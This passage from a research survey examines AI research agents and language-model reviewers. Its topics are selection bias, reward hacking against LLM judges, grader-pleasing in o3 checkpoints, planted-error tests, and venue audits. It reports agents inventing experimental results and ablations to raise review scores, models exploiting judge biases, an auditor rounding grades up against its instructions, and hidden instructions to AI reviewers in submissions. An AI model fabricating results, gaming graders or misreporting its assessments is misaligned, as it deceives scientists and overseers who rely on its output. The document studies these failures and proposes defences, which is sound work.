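The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring draft scores about 1.54 × 0.86 ≈ 1.32 points above the average draft. Quality accounts for 0.25 / 0.74, or 34%, of the variance in scores, so the top-scoring draft is on average only 0.34 × 1.32 ≈ 0.45 points better than the average draft, and the rest of the difference is scoring error in its favour.

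A fresh review of the winner removes only the random part of that error, not a bias towards, say, confident claims. The table compares purely random error with a case in which a lasting bias makes up about half of the error variance (0.24 of 0.49):

| Average lead of the winning draft | All error is random | Half is a lasting bias |
|---|---|---|
| Score that won the selection | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| Score in a fresh review | 0.45 | 0.88 |
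| True quality | 0.45 | 0.45 |

A different reviewer with the same bias would also report 0.88. Only a reviewer without it would report 0.45.

Averaging several reviews of each draft before choosing one helps the agent select better drafts. If all the error is random, averaging four reviews per draft lowers the winner's score to 0.94 points above average but raises its quality to 0.63 points above average.

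An agent can also select among proposals before carrying out the research. *Evolving and Executing Research Plans via Double-Loop Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that revises and combines a pool of ten research proposals over five generations. In each generation it keeps the proposals that a language-model review panel rates highest, and at the end it carries out the winning proposal. A language-model judge gave the finished papers 4.01 out of 5, compared with 3.94 for the best competing system. The panel and the judge both work from conference review forms, so a small shared bias could explain the 0.07 lead.

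### CycleResearcher and invented results

Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *CycleResearcher*, combined selection with training. They first trained a reviewer model, CycleReviewer, on human reviews of about 4,200 ICLR 2024 submissions. A writing model, CycleResearcher, then wrote three papers from each of many reference lists, and CycleReviewer scored them. Training made the writing model more likely to produce papers like the highest-scoring of the three and less likely to produce papers like the lowest-scoring. They then repeated the cycle with the updated model.

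The team discloses that the writing model made up its experimental results to save time. The reward could therefore depend only on how convincing the idea, the design and the invented numbers looked, not on whether a method worked.

Training raised the average score from 5.12 to 5.36. Selection had a much larger effect, because the best of 100 papers scored 7.02 on average. Three experts in language processing then read papers that the team had selected in this way:

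| Papers | CycleReviewer's average | Human average |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted conference papers | 5.69 | 6.4 |
| CycleResearcher, best of 100 | 7.02 | 4.8 |
| The AI Scientist, 2024 version | 4.31 | 3.6 |

CycleReviewer scored the selected papers 1.3 points higher than accepted papers, while three human experts scored them 1.6 points lower. The human comparison is rough because the accepted papers' scores came from conference reviewers rather than from those experts. The experts also read none of CycleResearcher's unselected papers, so it is unknown how much of the 1.66-point gain from selection reflected better quality.

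The experts preferred CycleResearcher's papers to those of The AI Scientist, which runs its experiments, and rated them sounder (2.6 against 2.2 out of 4). The experts saw only the main text. Human ratings can therefore also reward invented results if the raters don't see the artifacts.

Weng and colleagues name reward hacking as a limitation. Their reviewer model stays fixed while the writing model changes, so the writing model can converge on superficial patterns that earn too much reward. They propose updating the two models together.

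### Revision loops that run experiments

Revision also creates pressure to fabricate, because reviewers request evidence that the agent may not have. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes a writing agent that often invented ablations after an AI reviewer asked for more of them, and the review score then rose. The developers told the agent not to invent results and gave it the real experimental results to write from. Providing the real results proved particularly important.

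Some newer systems can run the missing experiments. *ScientistTwo* (2026) describes an agent that responds to simulated reviews by running supplementary experiments. In tests on 49 research problems from ICML 2026, revising against one AI reviewer also raised the acceptance rate under another, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, mostly in the first round.

Vats, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *AppliedScientist*, studied such a loop in more detail, starting with 25 rejected and five borderline-accepted ICLR papers that had public code. In each of five rounds, their agent edited the code, ran new experiments and rewrote the manuscript. A separate AI reviewer then read only the new manuscript, with no memory of earlier versions, and wrote the review that guided the next round. The agent also saw the score. A full run cost about $65 per paper.

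The average score from this reviewer rose 1.16 points, from 5.37 for the original papers to 6.53 for each paper's best revision. The average score from the Stanford tool, whose reviews the agent never saw, rose 0.65 points, from 5.50 to 6.15. Vats and colleagues conclude that the revisions brought "genuine gains in paper quality rather than optimization towards a single reviewer".

Part of these gains may be luck, since counting only the best of five revisions is a form of selection. Even if all five were equally good, the highest of their scores would on average be 1.16 standard deviations of the review noise above a typical one. The team publishes full score histories from its own reviewer for ten randomly chosen papers, which give these averages:

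| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original | 5.3 |
| All five revisions | 5.5 |
| Final revision | 5.8 |
| Best-scoring revision | 6.6 |

The gain is 1.3 points at the best revision but only 0.5 at the final one, with a standard error of about 0.4. The papers seem to improve over the rounds, from an average of 5.0 after the first revision to 5.8 after the fifth. The Stanford tool's gain is also partly luck if the best revision was the one that tool scored highest.

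### Does a second reviewer show real improvement?

The Stanford result makes it unlikely that the agent only learned the quirks of one reviewer, but two reviewers can have the same weakness. In the adversarial repackaging experiments, edits that left the evidence unchanged kept about 60% of their score gain when a different model reviewed the papers. The score gain from the Stanford tool was similar, at 56% of the gain from AppliedScientist's own reviewer, so the second score alone doesn't show whether the science improved or only its packaging.

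The case for real improvement rests more on what the agent did. It had instructions to keep the central contribution fixed and not to reframe the paper as a different project. In revising a paper on hidden backdoors in image models, it corrected a flaw in the original measurement. The trigger that activates the backdoor covers part of the image, which lowers image quality even in a clean model. According to the AI reviewer, the revision separated the total loss of 76.4% into 30.4 points from the covering and 46.0 from the backdoor.

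The unresolved criticisms also support the team's conclusion. The agent resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in execution, such as missing baselines, but only two of 18 weaknesses in the idea. Fourteen of the unresolved novelty objections cited earlier work, and the team confirmed by hand that the cited papers existed and supported the objections. A reviewer that accepted any confident reply would probably have dropped more of these objections.

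However, the execution category also includes unclear writing and unsupported claims, which an agent can fix without new evidence. Because the reviewer never sees the code or logs, an invented ablation could also satisfy it. The papers probably improved, but the scores do not show by how much.

Vats and colleagues also ran the agent with a fixed instruction to criticise its own work, and its scores rose much less than with the reviewer's guidance. They did not have the Stanford tool score these self-revised papers, which would be a useful comparison. If the tool also scored the reviewer-guided versions much higher, the guidance would have produced something that raises another reviewer's scores, although that could still be presentation.

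### Training against a language-model judge

Developers often train models on tasks without a single right answer by having a language-model judge grade each response against a rubric, or list of criteria. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen models on medical and scientific questions with a cheap judge, GPT-4o-mini. Every 20 training steps, they had a stronger judge from another company, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade the models' answers to separate test questions.

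Both scores rose at first. On the medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept climbing to 72%. On the science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak. If the stronger judge were only stricter by a constant amount, the two scores would have moved together, so the later training was probably teaching the model to raise the training judge's score without improving its answers.

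Ordinary judges have many biases at once, and nobody knows exactly when a model starts to exploit one. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by adding a known bias themselves:

reward = ordinary judge's score + 0.5 · *b*

Here *b* is 1 if the answer contains a chosen feature, such as particular words or praise for itself, and 0 otherwise. The ordinary judge's score serves as the measure of quality. In six of eight experiments, the model learned to add the feature while the ordinary score levelled off or fell. A model that learned to praise its own answers scored 36.1 on a health benchmark, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without the bonus.

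The model learned to exploit a bias sooner when the rewarded feature already tended to accompany good answers. In the instruction-following experiments, it began to exploit favoured words after 116 steps, a favoured format after 301 and self-praise after 478. Early in training, good answers were slightly more likely than bad ones to contain the favoured words, and less likely to contain self-praise. If the same holds for research papers, a model would learn to exploit a bias towards features such as long appendices and extra ablation tables particularly early, because they often accompany careful work.

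### Which loopholes training finds

A judge may have a serious flaw that training never exploits, because the model never produces the answer that would trigger it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predicted the first loophole a model would exploit by multiplying two numbers that they could measure before training:

exposure = *N* · *p* · *a*

*N* is the number of responses per training step, *p* is how often the model produces a certain kind of bad answer, and *a* is how often the judge accepts it. So exposure is the expected number of times per step that training rewards such an answer.

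Suppose a model writes 256 papers per step. It invents an ablation in 2% of them, and the reviewer accepts 60% of those, for an exposure of about 3.1 accepted papers per step. It writes a false theorem in 0.1% of them, and the reviewer accepts 95% of those, for an exposure of about 0.24. Training would probably reinforce inventing ablations first, even though the reviewer accepts false theorems at a higher rate.

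The experiments used mathematics problems and 14 kinds of empty answer, such as a lone bracket or a bare claim to be correct. Models exploited a loophole in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first loophole exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but it was the one the judge accepted most often in only six of them.

The base model almost never produced these answers (19 times in 174,760 responses), so Lyu and colleagues had to add them to its earlier training data. Without that addition, the model didn't learn to exploit any loophole within 300 steps. Research agents may be more prone to gaming from the start. In SciIntegrity-Bench, agents made up data in more than half of the runs with missing data, and the panel in BadScientist accepted many papers with invented results. If both rates were similar in training, fabrication would be frequent and often rewarded from the first step.

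Exploitation also happened only on hard problems. The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares several responses to the same problem and reinforces those that beat the group's average. In a group of eight with a share *q* of accepted responses, each accepted one gets a weight of

√(7(1 − *q*) / (8*q*))

If the judge accepts six of the eight attempts, each accepted attempt gets a weight of 0.54. If it accepts only one, that attempt gets a weight of 2.47, and on a hard problem it may be the cheat. Writing a good research paper is hard, so honest successes may be too rare to outweigh accepted cheats.

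### Models that learn to please their grader

Besides exploiting particular loopholes, a model can learn the more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and supplying it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues tested for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), using versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points of a training run without safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version on different sets of invented documents. One set stated that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other stated the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

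| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

Beliefs about the grader changed the later version's behaviour by 78 percentage points and the earlier version's by 16. On coding tasks, later versions also tended to favour the grader over users or developers more than earlier versions did. In another experiment, a model trained on cheating was more than twice as sensitive to the grader's supposed preferences as the original model.

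These experiments did not involve research papers. If the tendency carries over to them, a research agent that can guess what a reviewer rewards might adapt its papers to that reviewer without ever having trained against it. Published guidelines and sample reviews would make guessing easier.

### Held-out reviewers and human ratings

The easiest check for gaming is a held-out reviewer, whose scores played no part in selection, revision or training. If its scores fall, as they did in the *Rubric Dropout* experiments, that is strong evidence of gaming and a good reason to stop training. A rising score is weaker evidence of improvement because the two reviewers may share the same biases. Using reviewers from other model families reduces this problem only to the extent that their biases differ.

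The check also fails if the supposedly held-out reviewer helped guide the revisions. *ARISE* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that writes survey papers with GPT-4.1 and revises them on the advice of GPT, Gemini and Claude reviewers. The final papers averaged 92.48 out of 100, or 92.43 with the GPT reviewer left out. This rules out a model favouring its own family's prose as the main explanation for the high score, but it doesn't rule out gaming, because the Gemini and Claude reviewers had also guided the revisions.

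Human ratings are better evidence for ARISE. Four experts scored five of its surveys before and after revision, and the average rose from 70.2 to 83.7. This 13.5-point gain is larger than the six-point gain the AI reviewers reported for ARISE's papers, so a loop guided by AI reviewers can produce improvements that people value. The result is most convincing if the experts did not know which version was which. Survey papers are a favourable case, because an agent can fix many of their faults by reading and rewriting, without running experiments.

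A similar test of AppliedScientist would be affordable. Suppose individual reviewers' scores for the same paper typically vary by 1.5 points. For each of the 30 papers, three human reviews of the original and three of the final version would then measure the average gain with a standard error of about 0.22 points, enough to detect a gain of 0.65. The reviewers should also have the code and logs, given how the experts treated CycleResearcher's invented results.

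### Query limits and verified rewards

A venue can limit how often authors query its reviewer, which prevents them from scoring many drafts and submitting the one that scores highest. The limit would have to be very strict to stop them from revising a paper to raise its score. One earlier abstract-only method needed more than two thousand model calls per paper, but Yang and colleagues' adversarial repackaging needs at most about 27 reviews, and Baumann and colleagues' one-pass rewrites need only one. Authors can also avoid the limit by testing drafts on a different model.

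Developers who train a model control the reward and can vary it during training. The *Rubric Dropout* method ignores a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no single trick earns a reward every time. On the science questions, this raised the score that the stronger judge gave the largest model late in training by up to 7 points. That score still fell by at least 16 points from its peak, so the method slows the exploitation but does not stop it.

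Tying the reward to something outside the generated text addresses the cause more directly. *Debate as Reward* (Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to propose research ideas and rewarded it only when its idea matched the one in a published paper on the same question. Early judges still made mistakes, and the model learned to write ideas that were too long or too vague, or sometimes only a placeholder. The judge, which was given the published paper's abstract, filled in the missing idea itself and approved the result.

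Splitting the judgement between two analyst models and a final evaluator raised the share of approvals that were correct from 85% to 100% on 177 expert-labelled examples. This is encouraging but does not prove that the judge is safe to train against. Even if all 177 examples had been approved correctly, the true error rate could be as high as 1.7% at 95% confidence. The examples also came from earlier training runs, so they cannot include tricks that might emerge in later training. Matching a published idea is also weak evidence of whether a new idea is good.

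For whole papers, developers could withhold the reward until a separate program has rerun the experiments and confirmed the main numbers. CycleResearcher's invented results would receive no reward under this rule. An agent could still pass with an experimental shortcut, so the program would need to use new random seeds and test data the agent has never seen.

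## Testing reviewers with planted errors and tying scores to findings

A reviewer can resist gaming only if it detects a paper's flaws and lowers the score because of them. Language-model reviewers often detect a flaw but barely change the score. In the *PaperAnchor* test, most reviews quoted at least one of the five planted wrong numbers, but the errors lowered the score by less than 3.5 points out of 100. Deleting the five numbers lowered it slightly less, by no more than the usual difference between two reviews of the same paper. A research agent that revises its drafts to raise such a score would get little warning that a number was false.

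A small penalty may be fair when the wrong numbers look like typos. A more demanding test is to plant a flaw that undermines the paper's main claim, then check both the review and the score.

### How a planted-error test works

A full planted-error test has the same reviewer assess both the original paper and the altered one, which gives three measurements:

- Detection rate: the share of altered papers in which the review identifies the planted flaw.
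- False-alarm rate: the share of original papers in which the review reports a flaw that isn't there.
- Score drop: the average score of the originals minus that of the altered papers.

A high false-alarm rate indicates a reviewer that objects to everything. The score drop from a planted error is the counterpart of the score change in a test that holds content fixed.

Results depend on the kind of flaw. The audit *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) includes simple contradictions, such as a speed-up of 2.25× that becomes 2.5× in the abstract, and invalid statistics, such as a gain called significant despite a p-value of 0.08. A few of its errors contradict only a figure, so a reviewer that reads only the text cannot find them.

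The severity of a planted error also matters. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) planted 1,164 contradictions in 257 conference papers and graded each by its distance from a main claim. They first had a language model map the links between each paper's claims, evidence and methods. A contradiction zero links away attacks a main claim itself, while one several links away concerns a detail. Review systems found fewer contradictions as the distance grew, which suggests that they focus most on the most serious errors.

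Planted errors can be easier to spot than real ones. People who read 50 of these contradictions judged that 34% did not fit smoothly with the surrounding sentences. A reviewer might therefore react to awkward wording without understanding the scientific problem.

A test that uses only one kind of overclaim can also mislead. Chen and colleagues tested seven judges and found them about 12 percentage points more likely to change their verdict when an edit broadened a claim than when it made the claim more forceful. A reviewer that catches a broad claim such as "works on all datasets" may therefore still miss a forceful one such as "substantially and consistently improves".

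### Tampered ML

*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) is the most demanding recent test of whether models recognise bad experiments. It uses short experiment proposals instead of full papers. Claude Opus 4.6 took a central experiment from each of 981 highly rated NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR papers and described it in a proposal of about 1,050 words. The model then planned a flaw and wrote a second version containing it, usually by changing about 2% of the text. Automatic checks confirmed that the edit changed the experiment and that a reader could detect the flaw without the original paper. The team removed pairs of proposals that a panel of models found easy, which left 1,858 pairs.

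In about a fifth of the pairs, the flawed design changes a second factor along with the one under test, so nobody could tell which one caused the result. Other flaws include tuning one method more than the others, using a metric that does not match the claim, and leaking test data.

The team tested 22 models. Each model saw both versions of a proposal and chose the sounder one. It did this once in each order and scored a point only if it was right both times, so random guessing would score 25%. Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9%. Opus 4.6 scored only about 43%, even though it had written the flaws. Fable 5 scored 79.6% on the pairs it agreed to answer, or 73.5% if its refusals count as errors.

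Opus 5's result of 77.9% may be closer to the best possible result than it appears. Ebadian and colleagues estimate from human checks of a sample that 86% of the pairs contain a real and consequential flaw. In many of the others, the checkers thought the altered design was a defensible alternative.

A reviewer normally sees one paper, with no sounder version to compare it with. The team therefore had models score each proposal separately from 0 to 100, three times, on 1,000 of the pairs. A model was right if it gave the original the higher average, and a tie counted as half. Opus 5's accuracy was 68.8% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's was 67.6%, where guessing gives 50%. The best model therefore gave the flawed design an equal or higher score in at least 31% of pairs. Writing a rubric for each pair did not close the gap between separate scoring and direct comparison.

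These tests do not give a false-alarm rate, because one proposal in every pair is flawed. Measuring one would require a cut-off, such as 50 points, and a count of the original proposals that score below it.

Newer models are mostly more consistent than those of 2025, though progress has been uneven. The table shows how often a model was right in one order and wrong in the other:

| Model | Year | Right in only one order |
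|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2026 | 23% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2025 | 21% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | 14% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2025 | 26% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2026 | 24% |

A model that is wrong in both orders still counts as consistent, so a consistent model may not be accurate. But stronger models generally did better on every kind of flaw, and Opus 5 at its lowest reasoning setting matched or beat most other models at their best settings.

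When a model was right in only one order, its reasoning in that order correctly explained the planted flaw 85.5% of the time. The model could therefore identify the flaw but did not always base its choice on it. It might dismiss the flaw as standard practice, or treat extra detail as a sign of rigour. One model chose a design that leaked information because the proposal disclosed the leak, while the sound version left the procedure unspecified. An author could exploit this by describing a bad experiment precisely and openly.

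On 896 of the harder pairs, models were more accurate when the team told them that one design contained a flaw, and more accurate still when it named the type of flaw. Accuracy also improved when models received separate critiques of the two designs, sorted by severity, without being told that either had been altered. A venue cannot tell a reviewer which flaw to expect, but it could ask about each type in turn and collect the findings before asking for a judgment.

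### Training reviewers to find flaws

Many reviewer models learn by imitating human reviews and scores. In *PaperCritic*, Ryu, Cho and colleagues (2026) instead trained a model for one part of reviewing, finding reasons why a paper's evidence may not support its claims. A criticism counts as good if its premises are correct and it raises a moderate or serious doubt about a main claim. The training reward is an F₁ score, as in HackBench. Here precision is the share of a review's criticisms that are good, and recall is the share of the known good criticisms that the review covers.

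Suppose a review makes five criticisms, three of them good, and covers two of the four known criticisms. Its precision is 0.6, its recall is 0.5 and its reward is about 0.55. Adding vague objections would lower its precision, and saying little would lower its recall.

The known criticisms came from a set of 23,215 that people and GPT-5.2 had made about 989 ICLR submissions. GPT-5.4, which agreed with human experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other, rated 27% of the set as both correct and important, 28% as correct but not a serious threat to a main claim, and 45% as resting on false or uncertain premises.

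The trained model has four billion parameters, but it outperformed much larger commercial models on ICLR papers kept out of training. Training on paper reviews also improved its reviews of computer code and legal contracts. The experiments do not test whether an author could rewrite a paper to make the model's criticisms disappear. PaperCritic gives no overall score for an author to inflate, but a venue that wanted a decision would have to derive a decision from the criticisms.

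*ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026) presents an agent that still scores papers but gathers evidence first. It reads a paper section by section and keeps a log of claims, open questions and notes. It marks each claim as unverified, supported, weak or invalid, and can change the mark as it reads on. Every strength and weakness in the final review has to cite entries in the log. Two people checked 120 of these points and found that 84.2% were supported by log entries that accurately reflected the paper. Misread tables caused many of the errors.

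Fang and colleagues also planted one logical error in each of 115 papers. ProReviewer reported 27% of the errors, compared with 21% for the best competing system, which used a far larger model. ProReviewer had recorded some of the other errors in its log but left them out of its reviews.

Gathering evidence first does not guarantee that the score follows from it. ProReviewer chooses its own score, and part of its training rewards agreement with the average human score:

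score reward = max(0, 1 − |model's score − human average| / 9)

A score one point too high lowers this component by only 0.11. The training data were ordinary submissions, so training never required the model to score sound and flawed versions of the same paper differently. The planted-error test counted the planted errors that the reviews mentioned but did not measure how much those errors lowered the scores. As with PaperCritic, the main experiments did not include papers rewritten to raise their scores.

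### Critical findings and passing grades

In *The Last Human-Written Paper*, Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026) found that an auditor can detect nearly every serious flaw and still give a passing grade. They propose replacing papers with structured packages that contain a project's claims, code, results and failed attempts. Their auditor, an agent built on Claude, reads a package without running its code, lists problems by severity, grades six qualities from 1 to 5 and reports an overall mean.

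The team planted five flaws in each of 23 packages:

| Planted flaw | Detected |
|---|---|
| Claim that cites an experiment that does not exist | 23 of 23 |
| Claim that recommends an approach recorded as a failure | 23 of 23 |
| Narrow claim widened to cover every case | 23 of 23 |
| Main claim with no statement of what would refute it | 21 of 23 |
| Experiment linked to a claim that does not exist | 5 of 23 |

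These rates are higher than a reviewer of ordinary papers could expect. The package format makes several of the flaws easy to find, and a simple program could catch broken links and missing fields. The successful overclaim test widened the claims, a kind of edit that the judges in the study by Chen and colleagues noticed more readily. The benchmark counts only hits on planted flaws, so it gives no false-alarm rate.

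The grades did not match the findings. In 17 of the 23 packages, the auditor rounded its overall mean up just enough to reach the acceptance threshold. For example, grades of 4, 4, 4, 4, 3 and 3 have a mean of 3.67, which reaches a threshold of 3.7 only if rounded up. The official procedure already derived the overall grade from the mean and a minimum for each quality, but the auditor itself reported the mean.

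The auditor also reported a critical problem in 22 packages because they recommended a failed approach. Its instructions were to grade the relevant quality 1 or 2 when a package's claims contradicted its record of failures. It gave all 22 a 3 or 4. This resembles the concern-acceptance conflict in BadScientist, but the error is clearer because the instructions specified the right grade.

### Computing the verdict from the findings

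Liu and colleagues conclude that language models should list findings and leave the verdict to a fixed calculation. They suggest this for the next version of their auditor and have not tested it. A simple rule might start every paper at 8 points, with an acceptance threshold of 6:

score = 8 − (number of major findings) − 0.25 × (number of minor findings)

If there is any critical finding, the score cannot exceed 3. The rule treats four reviews as follows:

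| Review | Critical | Major | Minor | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed paper, leaked test data found | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Reject |
| Honest paper, correctly reviewed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6.5 | Accept |
| Same honest paper, one false major finding | 0 | 2 | 2 | 5.5 | Reject |
| Same honest paper, one false critical finding | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Reject |

Without the cap, the paper with leaked data would score at least as well as a paper with two major problems, even though the leak makes its results worthless as evidence. A weighted sum lets good qualities make up for a fatal flaw, and the cap prevents this. A program does the arithmetic, so nobody can round the result up.

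This strictness can also hurt the honest paper, because one false critical finding lowers its score by 3.5 points and gets it rejected. Suppose a venue has 1,000 submissions, of which 50 contain a critical flaw. The reviewer finds 80% of these flaws but also reports a false critical flaw in 10% of the other 950 papers. The rule then rejects 40 papers for real flaws and 95 for false ones. If the venue would otherwise have accepted 30% of those 95, the reviewer's mistakes keep out about 29 papers.

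A second check of each critical finding would reduce the damage. If it upholds 90% of the real findings and 20% of the false ones, the venue rejects 36 papers for real flaws and 19 for false ones, and about six papers wrongly lose their place. The check also lets four more flawed papers avoid the cap. It works only if it does not make the same mistakes as the reviewer.

A fixed rule can also go wrong when a criticism is correct but matters less than the rule assumes. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) tested AIPR, a language-model score for sorting manuscripts, against real conference decisions. AIPR underrated some papers that the conference had chosen for oral presentation because it gave too much weight to real but forgivable gaps. In one case, AIPR flagged a paper for making broader claims than its theory covered. A human reviewer had also called the theory "a bit specious" but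 gave the paper a 10. Editors would need a way to overrule a fixed rule in such cases, with a written reason.

Because the rule ignores praise, it would remove one route to a higher score. Some scores in the adversarial repackaging experiments rose even as the criticism became harsher, which could not happen under a rule that counts only findings. But rewriting a paper can also soften the criticisms it receives, and under the rule, downgrading a finding from critical to major could raise the score by several points.

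The venue could have a program, rather than the reviewer, set the severity of each finding by the distance between the faulty statement and the nearest main claim, as Teo and colleagues did for planted contradictions. A language model would still have to map how the paper's statements connect, so a persuasive author might influence the map instead. The rule would also need to count missing evidence as a finding. Otherwise, a vague paper would score well because it gives the reviewer little to criticise.

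Nobody has measured how much a computed verdict reduces gaming. Researchers could apply the rule to existing reviews of original and repackaged papers, then compare how much repackaging changes the computed score and the score the reviewer chose.

### When the evidence changes and the answer does not

Planted errors show whether a reviewer objects to a flaw. Another test changes the evidence and checks whether the conclusion changes accordingly. Zhang and Li (2026) developed this test in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* for AI agents that answer biology questions by analysing data. For each of 18 questions about gene activity in single cells, they made versions of the data with harmless changes, with the evidence for the correct answer removed, and with the evidence altered to support a different answer. They chose a statistic in advance to show which answer the data supported,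 and used it to check every version.

In one run, the agent was asked which gene identifies a certain type of cell after the correct gene had been deleted from the data. The agent noticed that the gene was missing but chose it anyway as "the only option left", and the benchmark gave the answer full marks.

Zhang and Li count an answer as grounded in the evidence only if the agent meets three conditions. It has to answer correctly from the original data, change its answer or say that the data are insufficient when the evidence is gone, and switch to the newly supported answer when the evidence is reversed:

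| Agent | Accuracy | Accuracy without any data | Correct and grounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 81% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94% | 80% | 35% |

The three Claude agents averaged 95% accuracy, but only 41% of their answers were both correct and grounded. Haiku, the least accurate agent, did best on the stricter measure, partly because when the evidence disappeared, it often changed its answer without saying that anything was missing. With only 18 questions, the ranking is uncertain.

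Most runs that kept the old answer after a reversal never mentioned a conflict between the data and established biology, even though such a conflict might reasonably lead an expert to distrust the data. These runs seem to have kept the old answer in large part because of prior knowledge. When the team replaced gene names with meaningless codes in ten of the tasks, the share of Claude runs that followed the reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%.

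Language-model judges had the same weakness. When Claude Opus 5.5 scored runs using the original answer key and a summary of each run, a randomly chosen run that followed the reversed evidence beat one that ignored it only 12% of the time, counting ties as half a win. Asking the judge to grade whether the answer followed from the data raised this to more than 70%.

### An evidence-reversal test for reviewers

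The same method could show how much of a review score depends on a paper's results. An experimenter would make three altered versions of each paper and leave its main claim, that the new method beats the existing one, as it is:

| Version | Change | Score if the reviewer follows the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Reorder the rows of the results table | Stays about the same |
| Withdrawn | Remove the results that support the main claim | Falls |
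| Reversed | Swap the new method's results with the existing method's | Falls |

The swap has to cover every table, figure and sentence that reports the numbers. If one old number remains, the reviewer may flag the inconsistency without detecting that the new method now loses. A program should then confirm from the altered tables that the existing method wins. The papers should also be too recent to be in the reviewer's training data, or have new names for the methods and datasets, just as Zhang and Li disguised the genes.

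The main result would be the share of papers that the reviewer accepts in the original version but rejects in both the withdrawn and reversed versions. Suppose a reviewer accepts 50 of 100 original papers, but rejects both altered versions for only 20 of those 50. For the other 30, the reviewer accepted at least one version with the main results withdrawn or reversed, so the original acceptances probably rested on the topic, the idea or the presentation. Each version would need several reviews, and the harmless version would show how many decisions change by chance.

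*PaperAnchor* reports the closest existing result, a small penalty for deleted numbers. That was a much weaker test, because it deleted only five numbers from the prose and the rest of the paper could still support its claims. A full test would also be relevant to repackaging, since presentation determines more of the score when a reviewer hardly responds to the results.

Even a reviewer that passed perfectly would still need artifact-aware review to catch invented results.

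## Audits, penalties and incentives at publication venues

A venue can also discourage gaming through its rules on what it checks, whom it punishes and how many papers each author may submit. Agents4Science, the October 2025 conference for papers with AI systems as main authors, for example, combined several checks and published the results. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) describes the process. The conference received 315 submissions and rejected 62 as incomplete. Three language-model reviewers, built on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, scored the other 253 from 1 to 6. A human expert then read each of the 79 papers that averaged at least 4, without seeing the AI reviews. The organisers used both kinds of review to choose 48 papers.

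The organisers tuned the reviewers' instructions on ICLR papers from 2022 and 2025 to raise the correlation between AI and human scores. Adding two points to every score doesn't change a correlation, so this tuning could not correct a model that scored papers too high overall. Gemini's average score was 4.23, compared with 3.0 for Claude and 2.30 for GPT-5. On the 79 papers, Gemini's scores differed from the experts' by 2.73 points on average. Gemini described one paper as "technically flawless", while the expert suspected that it showed only the positive results. Because the conference averaged the three scores, a paper could pass the threshold with a 6 from Gemini and only a 3 from each of the others. The experts saw none of the 174 papers below the threshold, so the data cannot show how many good papers were rejected.

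A separate program searched the web for every reference. It found matches for all the references in 111 papers (44%) and flagged at least one in each of the other 142, though a failed search does not prove a work is invented. Another program looked for hidden instructions to the AI reviewers and found them in two papers, neither of which the conference accepted.

A coding agent also audited the code that authors supplied, and Agents4Science's *Paper Submissions* page lists the audit results beside the review scores. The audit rated the award-winning BadScientist paper high risk, partly because the submission did not include its results. Bianchi and colleagues mention the reviews as the basis for acceptance, but not the audits. A risk rating that counts missing files alongside signs of fabrication justifies asking the authors for more material, as the audit recommended, but not a penalty.

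### What venues punish

Most penalties so far are for faults that a program can flag and a person can confirm, and false references are the clearest example. For its 2026 conference, ICLR used a tool to check submissions' references against databases and the web. The tool often flagged real works, such as papers cited under English translations of their titles, so at least three people examined each flagged submission. ICLR rejected submissions with confirmed false references and let authors appeal. ACL found nonexistent references in more than 100 papers that it had already accepted for 2026. It rejected those papers and required their authors to resubmit through the normal process.

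The preprint server arXiv goes further and suspends authors for a year if it has "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a model's output, according to CERN Courier (2026). Such evidence includes invented references and leftover instructions to fill in the real numbers from an experiment. Some authors must then publish in a reputable journal or conference before they can post freely again. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026) reports that research-integrity experts welcomed the rule but warned that it may be impossible to enforce at scale.

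Rules against AI-written text are less closely connected to gaming, because a paper's compliance doesn't show whether its results are real. NeurIPS required submissions to its 2026 position-paper track to be substantially human-written. Using an AI-text detector and other evidence, it rejected 178 of about 970 papers and requested proof, such as a version history, for 123 more. Changing the detector's settings to judge passages of about 100 words instead of 250 to 350 reduced the share of papers scoring at least 90% from 42.7% to 12.7%. ICLR (2025) used detectors only to pick papers for closer reading and required concrete evidence of a violation before acting. For 2027, ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* requires authors to disclose AI use and treats a substantial falsehood produced by a model as their own ethics violation, so authors cannot blame a research agent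 for an invented result.

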